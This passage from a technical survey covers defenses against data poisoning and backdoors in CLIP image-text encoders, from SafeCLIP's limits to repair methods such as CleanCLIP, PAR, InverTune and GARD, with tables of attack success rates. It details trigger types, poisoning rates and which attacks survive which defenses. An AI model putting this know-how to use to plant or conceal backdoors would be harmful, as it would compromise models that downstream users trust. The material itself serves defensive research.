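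Clean-label poison violates the assumption. RoCLIP will probably give a patched picture of a banana another caption about bananas, so the matching pass leaves the link between the patch and bananas in place. SafeCLIP has a similar problem. In a test with correctly captioned trigger images, Yang and colleagues found 94.5% of them in the risky set after the warm-up and took this as a sign that the method had recognized them. But the risky set contained about 89% of all pairs, so a random split would have put nearly as many of them there.

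Both methods nevertheless reduced the success rate of the clean-label patch attack to 0% in the papers that introduced them. The alterations may be largely responsible, since cropping and blurring can remove or distort a patch. The results are therefore weak evidence that the methods stop clean-label attacks with other triggers, and text-side attacks such as *ToxicTextCLIP* can succeed against them.

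The second assumption is a low poisoning rate. Yang and colleagues designed SafeCLIP for poisoning rates of at most 0.05% in targeted attacks and 0.15% in backdoor attacks. At 0.1%, one of 16 targeted attacks succeeded when the training set had a million pairs. At 0.5%, the warm-up no longer separated most of the poison from the clean data, although a patch attack at that rate still failed on the 80,000 photographs. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small set of trusted pairs would let SafeCLIP handle more poison, but did not test this.

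For a dataset of a billion pairs, these limits amount to 500,000 and 1.5 million poisoned pairs, more than most attackers could plant. The limits are a greater problem for small datasets, because an attacker needs only 50 poisoned pairs to reach the lower one in a dataset of 100,000.

It is less clear whether SafeCLIP can separate a few hundred poisoned pairs from a billion clean ones. The share of poisoned pairs in its first safe set fell from 0.0018% to 0.0004% when the dataset grew from 100,000 pairs to a million, then rose slightly to 0.0006% at 3 million. The largest dataset on which any of the three papers tested a defense is CC3M, and a billion pairs would be more than 300 times its size. Verma and colleagues ran the largest poisoned pretraining experiment in this line of work, on 6 million pairs, but they tested only the added losses.

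### Compute for a billion pairs

OpenAI's shorter CLIP run took about 74,000 GPU-hours for 32 passes over 400 million pairs. The same amount of compute covers 12.8 passes over a billion pairs, at about 5,800 GPU-hours per pass. If compute grows in proportion to the data, the reported timings give a rough estimate of the GPU-hours each defense would add.

RoCLIP needs no extra passes over the data, and each pass takes about 6% longer than an ordinary one. For a dataset of one billion captions, a 2% pool would contain 20 million, or about 40 gigabytes if each embedding has 1,024 two-byte numbers. A smaller pool might be enough, since pool size did not affect the protection in the small test.

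SafeCLIP's warm-up takes six passes, and the mixture takes as long as another 0.35. Updating the safe set adds 0.1 of a pass each time, provided that the builder checks only the most promising pairs again. For a run of $n$ passes, the relative increase is

$$\frac{6.35 + 0.1\,n}{n}$$

For $n = 32$, this is 30%, as Yang and colleagues report. It rises to 60% for $n = 12.8$ because the warm-up stays the same while the rest of the run gets shorter.

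The OTCCLIP paper reports that one pass took 1 hour 23 minutes with RoCLIP, 2 hours 7 minutes with OTCCLIP and 4 hours 11 minutes with SafeCLIP. It attributes SafeCLIP's longer time to also processing an altered copy of every risky pair, which nearly doubles the data. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, report that a SafeCLIP pass takes as long as an ordinary CLIP pass.

| Method | Source of the timing | Extra compute | Extra GPU-hours |
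|---|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP | SafeCLIP paper | 6% | 4,400 |
| SafeCLIP | SafeCLIP paper | 60% | 44,000 |
| SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP paper | 270% | 200,000 |
| OTCCLIP | OTCCLIP paper | 62% | 46,000 |

SafeCLIP would use less compute than the outlier method of Huang and colleagues, which doubles the compute, by the lower estimate, but much more by the higher one. A builder could reduce SafeCLIP's compute by shortening the warm-up. Using one single-modality pass instead of five lowers the increase in compute from 60% to 28%, but it lets about 1% of the poisoned pairs into the first safe set instead of 0.09%.

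OTCCLIP's estimate is based on a pool that stays at 10,000 captions. At that size, each matching pass over a billion images would require 10 trillion comparisons, and each comparison involves solving a separate transport problem. Enlarging the pool along with the dataset, as RoCLIP does, would make the computation grow with the square of the number of pairs.

A shorter run also disrupts SafeCLIP's schedule. The safe set grows by one percentage point per pass, so it would gain only about 13 points in 12.8 passes. If it started at 18%, as on CC3M, SafeCLIP would never apply the CLIP loss to more than about 31% of the data. In a run of 64 passes over a million pairs, the safe set grew to 80%, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 9.9% to 12.6% without any attack succeeding. Someone training for fewer passes would have to enlarge the safe set faster, and Yang and colleagues warn that this raises the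 risk of admitting poisoned pairs.

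## Repairing a poisoned encoder by fine-tuning on trusted pairs

Someone who downloads a checkpoint has no control over its pretraining, and a developer who discovers poisoned data after an expensive training run can rarely afford another. Both can fine-tune the model briefly on trusted pairs in the hope of removing the backdoor while preserving the rest of what the model learned. This requires neither the original training data nor knowledge of the trigger.

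Fine-tuning also takes little compute. At the rate of OpenAI's shorter CLIP run, ten passes over 250,000 pairs would take about 14 GPU-hours. The two main repair methods need 1.5 times the compute of ordinary CLIP training, so they would take about 22 GPU-hours.

### CleanCLIP

The best-known repair method is CleanCLIP, which Bansal and colleagues introduced in 2023. It combines the CLIP loss with the same single-modality losses that had failed to protect models during pretraining on poisoned data. For each trusted pair, CleanCLIP makes an altered copy of the image and an altered copy of the caption. If $\tilde z_j^I$ and $\tilde z_j^T$ are the embeddings of these copies, the single-modality loss is

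$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_j^I, \tilde z_j^I\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^I, \tilde z_k^I\rangle/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(\langle z_j^T, \tilde z_j^T\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^T, \tilde z_k^T\rangle/\tau)}\right]$$

CleanCLIP minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}$, where the weight $\lambda$ is 1 by default. The first term of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}$ pulls each image toward its own altered copy and away from the copies of other images in the batch. The second does the same for captions. Neither term compares an image with a caption, so the CLIP loss is needed to keep the two encoders aligned.

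Bansal and colleagues applied this to models they had trained on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs. They fine-tuned each model for 10 passes over 100,000 CC3M pairs without planted poison, starting at a fiftieth of the pretraining learning rate.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | CA before | CA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9% | 10.5% | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Faint overlay | 99.5% | 9.8% | 18.3% | 18.1% |
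| Slight warping | 99.2% | 0.1% | 18.8% | 18.7% |
| Patch, clean-label | 83.6% | 11.1% | 19.3% | 19.0% |

Fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy, but it removed only the warping backdoor. With 1,000 classes, random guessing would pick the attacker's class about 0.1% of the time, so an attack success rate of 10% still leaves the attacker with a usable backdoor.

The method needs both losses. With the CLIP loss alone, ASR stayed at 98% or more for the three dirty-label triggers and at 70% for the clean-label one. This loss only weakly corrects a model that already matches the trusted pairs well, and none of those pairs contains the trigger. The single-modality losses alone brought every ASR below 1%, but accuracy fell to 11–13% because the image and text encoders drifted out of alignment.

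Bansal and colleagues also backdoored a stronger model, OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP, by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The backdoored model had an ASR of 94.6% and an accuracy of 58.4%. CleanCLIP with 250,000 trusted pairs reduced the ASR to 17% and the accuracy to 57%.

### How repair changes the embeddings

To see what the repair had changed, Bansal and colleagues added the faint overlay to copies of 500 ImageNet images and compared each copy's embedding with the original's. They measured distance as 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, which gives 0 for identical embeddings and 2 for unrelated ones.

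| Model | Average distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Poisoned | 1.62 | 0.19 |
| Poisoned, then fine-tuned with the CLIP loss only | 1.58 | 0.21 |
| Poisoned, then repaired with CleanCLIP | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The figure for ordinary fine-tuning comes from conference slides by Bansal, Singhi and colleagues. In the poisoned model, the overlay overrides nearly everything else in the picture, and the triggered images form a separate group. After CleanCLIP, a triggered image of a dog again lies close to the original, though not quite as close as in a clean model.

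The distance is only a rough guide to the strength of a backdoor. Bansal and colleagues also fine-tuned the image encoder as an ordinary classifier on 50,000 labeled ImageNet images instead of using CleanCLIP. The distance was 0.71, larger than after CleanCLIP, yet ASR was at most 0.17% for all four triggers. This is a good option for users who have labeled images and need only a classifier with fixed classes. Fine-tuning on 5,000 images also removed the backdoor, but accuracy was only about 13%, compared with 41% with 50,000 images.

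Many users train a linear classifier on the embeddings of a downloaded encoder and leave the encoder unchanged, but this does not remove the backdoor. With the patch trigger, the attack succeeded 90% of the time against such a classifier, compared with 4% when the encoder had first been fine-tuned with CleanCLIP.

### Models pretrained with single-modality losses

CleanCLIP works much less well on models that have already trained on its single-modality losses. Verma and colleagues compared models pretrained with the CLIP loss alone and with the added losses. They also varied the dataset, the image encoder, the type of poison and the way it entered the model. They then ran CleanCLIP on 100,000 trusted pairs for 20 passes, trying between 8 and 14 learning rates, and looked for the most accurate model with an ASR of at most 5%. The table shows how much accuracy that model had gained or lost,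 relative to its accuracy before repair:

| Poisoned model | CLIP loss only | Losses added |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 3 million pairs | +3% | −17% |
| ResNet-50, 6 million pairs | +1% | −45% |
| ResNet-50, clean-label patch | +10% | −16% |
| Vision transformer, 6 million pairs | −30% | −41% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, fine-tuned on poisoned pairs | −17% | −33% |

In every comparison, repair reduced accuracy more with the added losses. On 6 million pairs, for example, accuracy fell from 23.9% to 13.1%. The first column also shows that CleanCLIP reduces accuracy more in some models than it did in the original experiments. OpenAI's CLIP had an accuracy of about 60%, and reducing its ASR to 5% lowered that by about ten percentage points even without the added losses.

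The reason such models are harder to clean is less clear. CleanCLIP may have little left to correct in a model already trained on the same losses. Verma and colleagues tested this explanation by also training the image encoder during repair to predict which of 1,000 groups an image belonged to. The backdoor persisted, even when a much stronger model assigned the groups. Stronger regularization, noise added to the weights, twice as many trusted pairs and 100 passes instead of 20 did not solve the problem either.

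They conclude that the added losses implant the backdoor more strongly, but this mostly restates the result. A possible explanation comes from Yang and colleagues' argument about grouping. If pretraining has taught the image encoder to group images by their trigger, repair has to undo that grouping as well as the link to the caption. This fits the results but is still a conjecture. The two kinds of model also differed in batch size (256 pairs for the CLIP loss alone, 128 with the added losses), which may account for part of the gap.

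Verma and colleagues advise builders to pretrain with the CLIP loss alone, accepting slightly lower accuracy so that they can clean the model later. This conflicts with SafeCLIP, which relies on single-modality training to keep poison out. Any backdoor that still gets past SafeCLIP may be harder to remove. People who download a checkpoint can't choose its training losses and may not know which ones its maker used.

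### Perturb and Recover

CleanCLIP's image alterations are another weakness. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, suspected that the method works on random-noise triggers because its alterations distort images in similar ways. They tested it on more structured triggers: colored stripes, low-contrast triangles and the word "Watermarked" printed across the image. CleanCLIP left most of these backdoors largely intact.

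Two further tests support their explanation. Raising the weight of the single-modality losses to as much as 1,000 hardly changed the ASR of a striped patch. When they added stripes to CleanCLIP's alterations, ASR fell from 62% to 0.1% for a faint striped overlay, but only from 42% to 35% for the printed word. A defender would have to guess the trigger to choose the right alterations.

Their own method, PAR, makes no such guess. It pushes the whole model away from its poisoned state and relies on the CLIP loss to restore its performance:

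1. Keep a frozen copy of the poisoned model.
2. For each batch of trusted pairs, compute the embeddings $z_j$ from the model under repair and $z_j^{0}$ from the frozen copy.
3. Measure how far the image embeddings have moved on average, and do the same for the captions to get $S_T$:

$$S_I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert z_j^I - z_j^{I,0}\rVert^2$$

4. Minimize the CLIP loss minus these distances, counting each distance only while it is no larger than a threshold $\delta$:

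$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbf{1}[S_I \le \delta]\,S_I + \mathbf{1}[S_T \le \delta]\,S_T\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Early in the repair, the push dominates and the CLIP loss rises. Once both distances exceed $\delta$, only the CLIP loss remains and accuracy recovers. If the model drifts back toward its old state, the push resumes.

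Singh and colleagues use the same distance as Bansal and colleagues and set $\delta$ to 2.15. This corresponds to an average cosine similarity of −0.075, so a repaired model's embedding of an image is almost unrelated to the old one. The model can still be accurate because classification depends only on the positions of image and caption embeddings relative to each other. Anyone who has stored embeddings from the old model, for instance in an image search index, would have to recompute them.

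PAR's loss does not guarantee that the backdoor disappears. In principle, a model could satisfy it by rotating all image and caption embeddings in the same way, which would preserve every similarity, including the one between the trigger and the attacker's caption. The evidence that PAR removes backdoors is therefore experimental.

Singh and colleagues backdoored OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP with 2,000 poisoned pairs among 400,000, then repaired it with 250,000 trusted pairs from CC3M. They tuned both repair methods on the striped patch and used the same settings for all triggers. Either method lowered accuracy from about 57–59% to 53–54%.

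| Trigger | ASR before | ASR, CleanCLIP | ASR, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Faint noise overlay | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Faint striped overlay | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| Triangles | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| Printed word | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |
| Slight warping | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 40.1% | 30.4% |

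PAR did at least as well as CleanCLIP on every trigger, but the striped patch still worked on two images in five afterward, and BadCLIP's optimized trigger still worked on nearly a third. A larger threshold removes more of the backdoor but lowers accuracy further.

PAR also depends somewhat on altered images. It adds random noise to some and cuts tiny pieces out of others. Without the noise, ASR for the striped overlay was 18.7% instead of 0.1%.

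The results also depend on the task. In a model with a small vision transformer (ViT-B/32), PAR reduced the attack success rate of the triangle trigger from 99.7% to 15.9% in classification. But when the same model retrieved captions for triggered images, the attacker's caption still appeared in the top five 91.5% of the time. A user who tested only classification would have concluded that the backdoor was mostly removed.

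### Changing captions or prompts

Xun and colleagues designed CleanerCLIP (called TA-Cleaner in an earlier version of their paper) mainly to counter BadCLIP. BadCLIP optimizes its trigger so that the encoder places triggered images among genuine images of the attacker's target class, which leaves no separate group for CleanCLIP to break up.

*CleanerCLIP* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2024) adds a comparison between captions to the CleanCLIP loss. For a small random part of the trusted pairs, the method writes two short versions of the caption. For example, it might turn "a brown dog chases a red ball" into "dog chases ball", which keeps the meaning, and "dog carries ball", which changes it. Training pulls the image toward the first version and away from the second. Because the method replaces nouns, verbs and adjectives at random, it should disrupt the link between the trigger and the attacker's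 text even if the defender doesn't know what that text is.

Xun and colleagues report that BadCLIP's attack success rate (ASR) is 52% lower with their defense than with CleanCLIP. Part of this advantage may come from CleanCLIP's settings. Singh and colleagues found that changing only those settings reduced BadCLIP's ASR against CleanCLIP from 89.6% to 40.1% at nearly the same accuracy.

Prompt tuning keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a small number of extra input vectors, called prompts. *Neural Antidote* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) learns prompts class by class, while repulsive visual prompt tuning puts them on the image side. Kong and colleagues argue that fine-tuning the whole model gives little protection against the best attacks and often lowers accuracy, especially when trusted data is scarce.

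The evidence is mixed on whether having fewer trusted pairs reduces accuracy. After PAR repaired a model poisoned with the striped patch, accuracy was 53.0% with 250,000 trusted pairs and 48.4% with 50,000, whereas CleanCLIP lost almost no accuracy on Bansal and colleagues' weaker models even with 10,000. Prompts leave the weights unchanged, so the backdoor remains in the model and could work again for anyone who uses the model without the prompts.

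### How many trusted pairs are enough

The number of pairs needed depends strongly on the trigger. The following ASRs come from Bansal and colleagues for CleanCLIP and from Singh and colleagues for PAR:

| Trusted pairs | CleanCLIP, noise patch | CleanCLIP, clean-label patch | CleanCLIP, faint noise overlay | PAR, striped patch | PAR, striped overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 27.5% | 5.9% | not tested | not tested |
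| 50,000 | 50.3% | 20.3% | 1.7% | 76.8% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 | 10.5% | 11.1% | 7.2% | 56.0% | 0.5% |
| 250,000 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 42.4% | 0.1% |

Bansal and colleagues report two figures, 7.2% and 9.8%, for the overlay with 100,000 pairs. With either method, patches need more trusted data than overlays, although patches are easier for people to see.

### Where trusted pairs come from

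In nearly all these experiments, the trusted pairs come from CC3M, which is web data. Bansal and colleagues assume that the copy they downloaded in January 2022 was clean, apart from the poison they added. But CC3M contains the birthday-cake pictures that Huang and colleagues found. A random sample of 100,000 pairs would include about 30 of them, so fine-tuning on it could reinforce the cake backdoor instead of removing it.

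A repair can fail even when the trusted pairs are much less contaminated than the pretraining data. Verma and colleagues put five poisoned pairs among 100,000 trusted ones, a tenth of the poisoning rate in pretraining. For the model pretrained with the CLIP loss alone, repairs that preserved accuracy now left an ASR of 30% to 50%. With the added losses, the model trained on 6 million pairs reached an ASR of 5% only after its accuracy had dropped by about 80%. For the one trained on CC3M, ASR never fell below 90%.

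PAR withstood more contamination in the one test Singh and colleagues ran. With 50 poisoned pairs among 250,000, ASR fell to 10.7% and accuracy was 50.8%, compared with 0.1% and 53.5% for an uncontaminated set. The trigger was the striped overlay, which PAR removes especially well, so PAR may tolerate less contamination when the trigger is a patch.

A random sample of web data may still be clean enough if poison is rare. If an attacker has planted 300 pairs among a billion, a sample of 100,000 contains an average of 0.03 poisoned pairs. That average rises to ten if the attacker controls 0.01% of the data, which is twice as many as in Verma and colleagues' test.

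Defenders can reduce this risk by filtering very strictly, since they need only a tiny part of the available data. If 100,000 pairs were poisoned at the same rate as the first safe set SafeCLIP selected from a million pairs, they would contain 0.4 poisoned pairs on average.

People could also check the pairs by hand. Checking 100,000 pairs at ten seconds each would take about 280 hours. Reviewers would notice false captions and many patches, but they could easily miss a faint overlay on an image with a correct caption.

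The trusted pairs can also come from an unrelated source, which is unlikely to contain the same attacker's trigger. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned their CC3M models on pairs from either COCO, a collection of carefully captioned photographs, or SBU Captions. Average ASR fell to 9.8% with COCO and 6.9% with SBU Captions, but accuracy also fell, from 18.9% to about 15%. The better source depended on the trigger. With COCO, the patch still worked 29% of the time and the overlay never did, while with SBU Captions the patch worked 2.5% of the time and the overlay 20%.

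Singh and colleagues avoided web photographs altogether. They repaired ViT-B/32 models with SynthCLIP, a dataset whose images come from a text-to-image model:

| Data for PAR | Striped patch: ASR | Striped patch: CA | Printed word: ASR | Printed word: CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 pairs from CC3M | 50.1% | 54.4% | 37.3% | 56.1% |
| 250,000 synthetic pairs | 15.9% | 50.0% | 5.9% | 49.5% |
| 500,000 synthetic pairs | 3.7% | 48.0% | 5.2% | 49.3% |

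Fine-tuning on synthetic pairs removed more of the backdoor than fine-tuning on real pairs, but it also lowered ImageNet accuracy more. The model found the right COCO captions about equally often after either repair. The lower accuracy probably doesn't fully explain the better removal, because with real pairs and a higher PAR threshold, the striped patch still had an ASR of 40.6% at an accuracy of 52.3%.

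Using synthetic data means trusting the image generator, which was also trained on web data. An attacker would need the generator to reproduce the trigger in its images, which seems unlikely unless someone has backdoored the generator too.

### Judging a repair without knowing the trigger

Researchers can measure the attack success rate (ASR) after every pass because they planted the trigger themselves. A defender can measure only clean accuracy, which is a poor indicator of whether the backdoor still works. The two CleanCLIP settings that left BadCLIP with ASRs of 89.6% and 40.1% had nearly the same clean accuracy, at 54.0% and 53.8%.

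Being unable to measure ASR matters most when the defender is deciding how long to train. Verma and colleagues found that models pretrained with the CLIP loss alone kept high accuracy and low ASR toward the end of the repair, so a defender could train for as long as the budget allowed and keep the final model. For models pretrained with the added losses, the best version appeared partway through. Further training could both lower accuracy and raise ASR, and the defender would have no way to tell which version to keep.

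A defender could plant a known trigger in a copy of the model, repair the copy and check whether the trigger still works. But a repair that removes one trigger may not remove others. The striped patch was the hardest trigger for PAR to remove in ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. In a larger vision transformer, PAR removed it completely, while the printed word still had an ASR of 17%. Testing several different kinds of trigger would be safer, though an attacker can always use one the defender has not tried.

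Repairing every downloaded model as a precaution substantially lowers accuracy. When Singh and colleagues applied PAR to OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP, which had no planted backdoor, its accuracy fell from 59.6% to 54.3%. In another test they repaired a model, poisoned it again and repaired it a second time, and each repair lowered accuracy by about five points.

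## Repairing an encoder by searching for its weak spots

CleanCLIP and PAR repair a model without the trigger, because the defender doesn't have it. Several later methods search for a substitute using adversarial examples, which are images with small changes optimized to disturb a model as much as possible. A backdoored encoder is unusually sensitive in certain directions, so the search tends to find changes that work much like the trigger. The defender can then train the model to ignore these changes.

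### Why a search can find the backdoor

The idea comes from work on ordinary image classifiers. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, searched for small changes to images that would make a ten-class model misclassify them. A clean model's errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, but a backdoored model put at least 40% of the changed images in the attacker's class, whichever class that was. The trigger had made that class easy to reach from any image, so the search often ended there.

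For a linear classifier, they also proved a lower bound on how much of the adversarial change's length lies in the trigger's direction. The bound approaches 0.38 as the margin between classes grows. A random change to one of their small test images would typically have less than 0.02 of its length in that direction. In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar sensitivity to changes in the weights that link an image encoder to a language model.

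*Adversarial Backdoor Defense in CLIP* (Kuang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) repairs a poisoned CLIP model using an adversarial perturbation computed from the model itself. The perturbation is added to 250,000 trusted images, and the model is fine-tuned on these images with slightly altered captions. This reduced the BadCLIP attack's success rate from 99.0% to 36.0%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 58.6% to 53.4%. Most of the protection came from the perturbation, since altered captions alone left the attack success rate at 75.7%.

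The 36.0% is only slightly below the 40.1% that Singh and colleagues got with a well-tuned CleanCLIP.

### InverTune: reconstructing a trigger

Sun, Li and colleagues, in *InverTune* (2026), use adversarial changes only to find out which class the attacker chose. They then reconstruct a trigger for that class and adjust the neurons that respond to it:

1. Optimize a single patch that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible. Compare how often the model predicts each class $y$ with and without the patch, and take the class with the largest increase as the attacker's target:

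$$y_t = \arg\max_y \big(P_{\text{adv}}(y) - P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)$$

2. Search for a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$ that turn any image $x$ into an image of the target class for the model. The mask determines where and how strongly the pattern covers the image:

$$\tilde x = m \odot t + (1-m)\odot x$$

3. Compare the network's activations for $x$ and $\tilde x$. Select the layers that change unusually strongly, divide their neurons into two groups by the size of the change, and keep the group that changes more.
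4. Tune only these neurons so that they respond to $x$ and $\tilde x$ in the same way, while the similarity between clean images and their captions stays as it was.

The search in step 2 minimizes a weighted sum of four losses:

$$5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$$

The first loss pulls $\tilde x$ toward the caption of the target class and away from those of other classes. The second and third keep its embedding and its appearance close to the original's, and the last keeps the mask small. For step 4, the loss is

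$$\sum_{i} \big(a_i(x) - a_i(\tilde x)\big)^2 + 0.5\,\big(s(x) - s_0(x)\big)^2$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of a selected neuron $i$, and $s$ and $s_0$ are the similarities between an image and its caption in the tuned model and the original one. The tuning takes only 200 steps on a single batch of 64 images, though the earlier steps use 50,000 trusted images from ImageNet.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP with six attacks, all aimed at the class "mushroom". In the model with the BadCLIP backdoor, the patch from step 1 raised the number of test images classified as mushrooms from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000. For BadEncoder, an attack that alters only the image encoder, the share of mushrooms rose by just 4.2 percentage points, although the next class gained only 0.6. The reconstructed triggers fooled the models 76% to 91% of the time. After tuning, no attack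 succeeded more than about 1% of the time with its real trigger, and clean accuracy was between 53.5% and 56.1%.

The adversarial patch from step 1 was enough to find the target, but it couldn't replace the reconstructed trigger for tuning the neurons. When Sun and colleagues tuned with the patch, BadCLIP still succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 0.5% with the full method. When they tuned with adversarial examples aimed at the correct class instead, it succeeded 33% of the time.

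These results weaken their theoretical argument that the optimized patch and the trigger are functionally equivalent. The argument assumes that the backdoor direction is the most efficient way to displace any embedding, which is close to its conclusion. In their measurements, both kinds of image moved toward the mushroom caption but formed separate groups in embedding space.

InverTune does little harm to a model without a backdoor. In two runs on a clean model, step 1 picked different classes, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. PAR lowered the accuracy of a clean ResNet-50 by about five points. Several backdoors in one model are harder to remove. In a model with four, one round of repair left three with ASRs of 21% to 23%, and a second round reduced all four ASRs to 2.3% or less. A defender should therefore repeat step 1 after each repair to see whether another class stands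 out.

### When InverTune picks the wrong target

The rest of the repair depends on the class found in step 1. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving InverTune wrong classes for the mushroom backdoor. "Agaric", a type of mushroom, worked nearly as well as the true target and left an ASR of 1.0%. "Maillot", which had ranked third in step 1, left 49%, and the unrelated class "bee" left 79%.

Wang and colleagues, who developed the competing method GARD, found triggers that cause this kind of error. They applied InverTune to a BadCLIP model with "banana" as the target, and InverTune correctly identified the target: its patch made the model predict "banana" for 76% of the images. But when they kept the target and replaced BadCLIP's small patch with an optimized trigger spread over the whole image, InverTune's patch produced "screen" 73% of the time.

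The repair that used "screen" as the target class lowered the attack success rate only from 93.8% to 72.6%. When Wang and colleagues supplied the correct class, the same procedure lowered it to 3.5%, with the same clean accuracy. Most of the failure therefore came from choosing the wrong target.

InverTune made a similar error on BadVision, an attack that spreads a faint, optimized trigger across the whole image. It identified the target as "maraca" instead of "mushroom", and the attack success rate was still 55.7% after the defense.

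Spread-out triggers don't always mislead InverTune. Sun and colleagues found the right target for two triggers that cover the whole image, a faint overlay and a wave pattern. The difficulty may be specific to triggers that attackers have optimized. Running step 1 with a whole-image perturbation as well as a patch might solve it, but neither group reports testing this.

### GARD: training against the largest displacements

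GARD searches for changes to an image that move its embedding as far as possible, then trains the model to move the embedding back. It doesn't try to identify the target or reconstruct the trigger. Because triggers can be local or spread out, GARD uses both local and spread-out changes.

Wang and colleagues first checked whether the two searches expose different backdoors. They applied each to 256 images and measured how much the probability of the attacker's class rose compared with a random change of the same kind. For BadVision, it rose by 30.6 percentage points with a whole-image perturbation and by 0.03 with a patch. For BadCLIP, it rose by 0.1 points with a whole-image perturbation and by 3.4 with a patch. The second increase was small, but the attacker's class still gained more than any of the other 999. The search used no information about the real trigger, a 16-by-16-pixel patch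 in the bottom right corner. Its own patch was 32 by 32 pixels and in the center.

The models' internal structure may explain this. *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that patch triggers mainly affect attention heads, which combine information from different parts of an image, while whole-image triggers mainly affect multi-layer perceptrons, which process each part separately. One member of that group also worked on GARD.

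For each trusted image $x$, GARD solves two maximization problems approximately, with six optimization steps each. Let $f(x)$ be the image's embedding, scaled to length 1. The first problem looks for a faint change $\delta$ to the whole image:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\big[1 - \langle f(x+\delta), f(x)\rangle\big]$$

The limit $\epsilon$ is 8/255, so no color value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The second problem looks for a patch $p$ with sides of $s = 32$ pixels. If $x \oplus p$ is the image with the patch pasted onto its center, the problem is

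$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in [0,1]^{s\times s\times 3}}\big[1 - \langle f(x\oplus p), f(x)\rangle\big]$$

The patch may take any colors, but it covers only about 2% of the image.

GARD then updates the model so that both changed images get nearly the same embedding as the clean one. For a batch of $N$ images, the loss for either kind of change $q$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[1 - \langle f(x_j^q), \mathrm{sg}(f(x_j))\rangle\big]$$

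where $x_j^q$ is the changed image. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ treats the clean embedding as fixed during the update. Otherwise the model could also reduce the loss by moving the clean embedding toward the disturbed one. The complete training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GARD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{whole}} + 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}$$

The CLIP loss keeps images aligned with captions. After each update, GARD searches for perturbations again on the next batch, so they adapt to the model's remaining weaknesses. Kuang and colleagues instead computed their perturbation before fine-tuning. This difference may explain why GARD can succeed without a reconstructed trigger, although nobody has tested its effect separately.

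Wang and colleagues removed parts of the loss to see whether GARD needs both searches. On ViT-B/32, they measured these ASRs:

| Training loss | BadCLIP (patch) | BadVision (whole image) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| CLIP loss only | 99.9% | 73.9% |
| CLIP loss and patch loss | 0.3% | 36.6% |
| CLIP loss and whole-image loss | 99.8% | 1.0% |
| All three | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The patch search is essential against BadCLIP, and the whole-image search is essential against BadVision. Neither search has to match the trigger exactly. A 24-pixel search patch also reduced BadCLIP's ASR below 1%, while a 16-pixel patch, the size of the real trigger, left it at 6.6%. Against BadVision, every perturbation limit from 2/255 to 16/255 worked.

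### How the repair methods compare

Wang and colleagues compared GARD with plain fine-tuning on the CLIP loss, CleanCLIP, PAR and InverTune. They gave the first three methods 500,000 pairs from CC3M, InverTune 50,000 ImageNet images and GARD 20,000. Each cell gives the result for ViT-B/32 first and then for ResNet-50, in percent:

| Attack (ASR after repair) | Fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | PAR | InverTune | GARD |
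|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored patch | 44.1 / 35.6 | 31.5 / 22.0 | 41.2 / 1.0 | 6.1 / 5.6 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Faint overlay | 75.7 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 2.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Wave pattern | 22.8 / 5.7 | 8.0 / 1.2 | 43.2 / 0.2 | 9.9 / 4.9 | 0.9 / 0.5 |
| BadEncoder | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 |
| BadCLIP | 89.6 / 89.7 | 77.5 / 20.0 | 19.6 / 2.5 | 4.7 / 6.1 | 0.8 / 0.0 |
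| BadVision | 38.1 / 11.5 | 18.4 / 28.7 | 11.8 / 2.1 | 55.7 / 33.5 | 0.6 / 0.1 |
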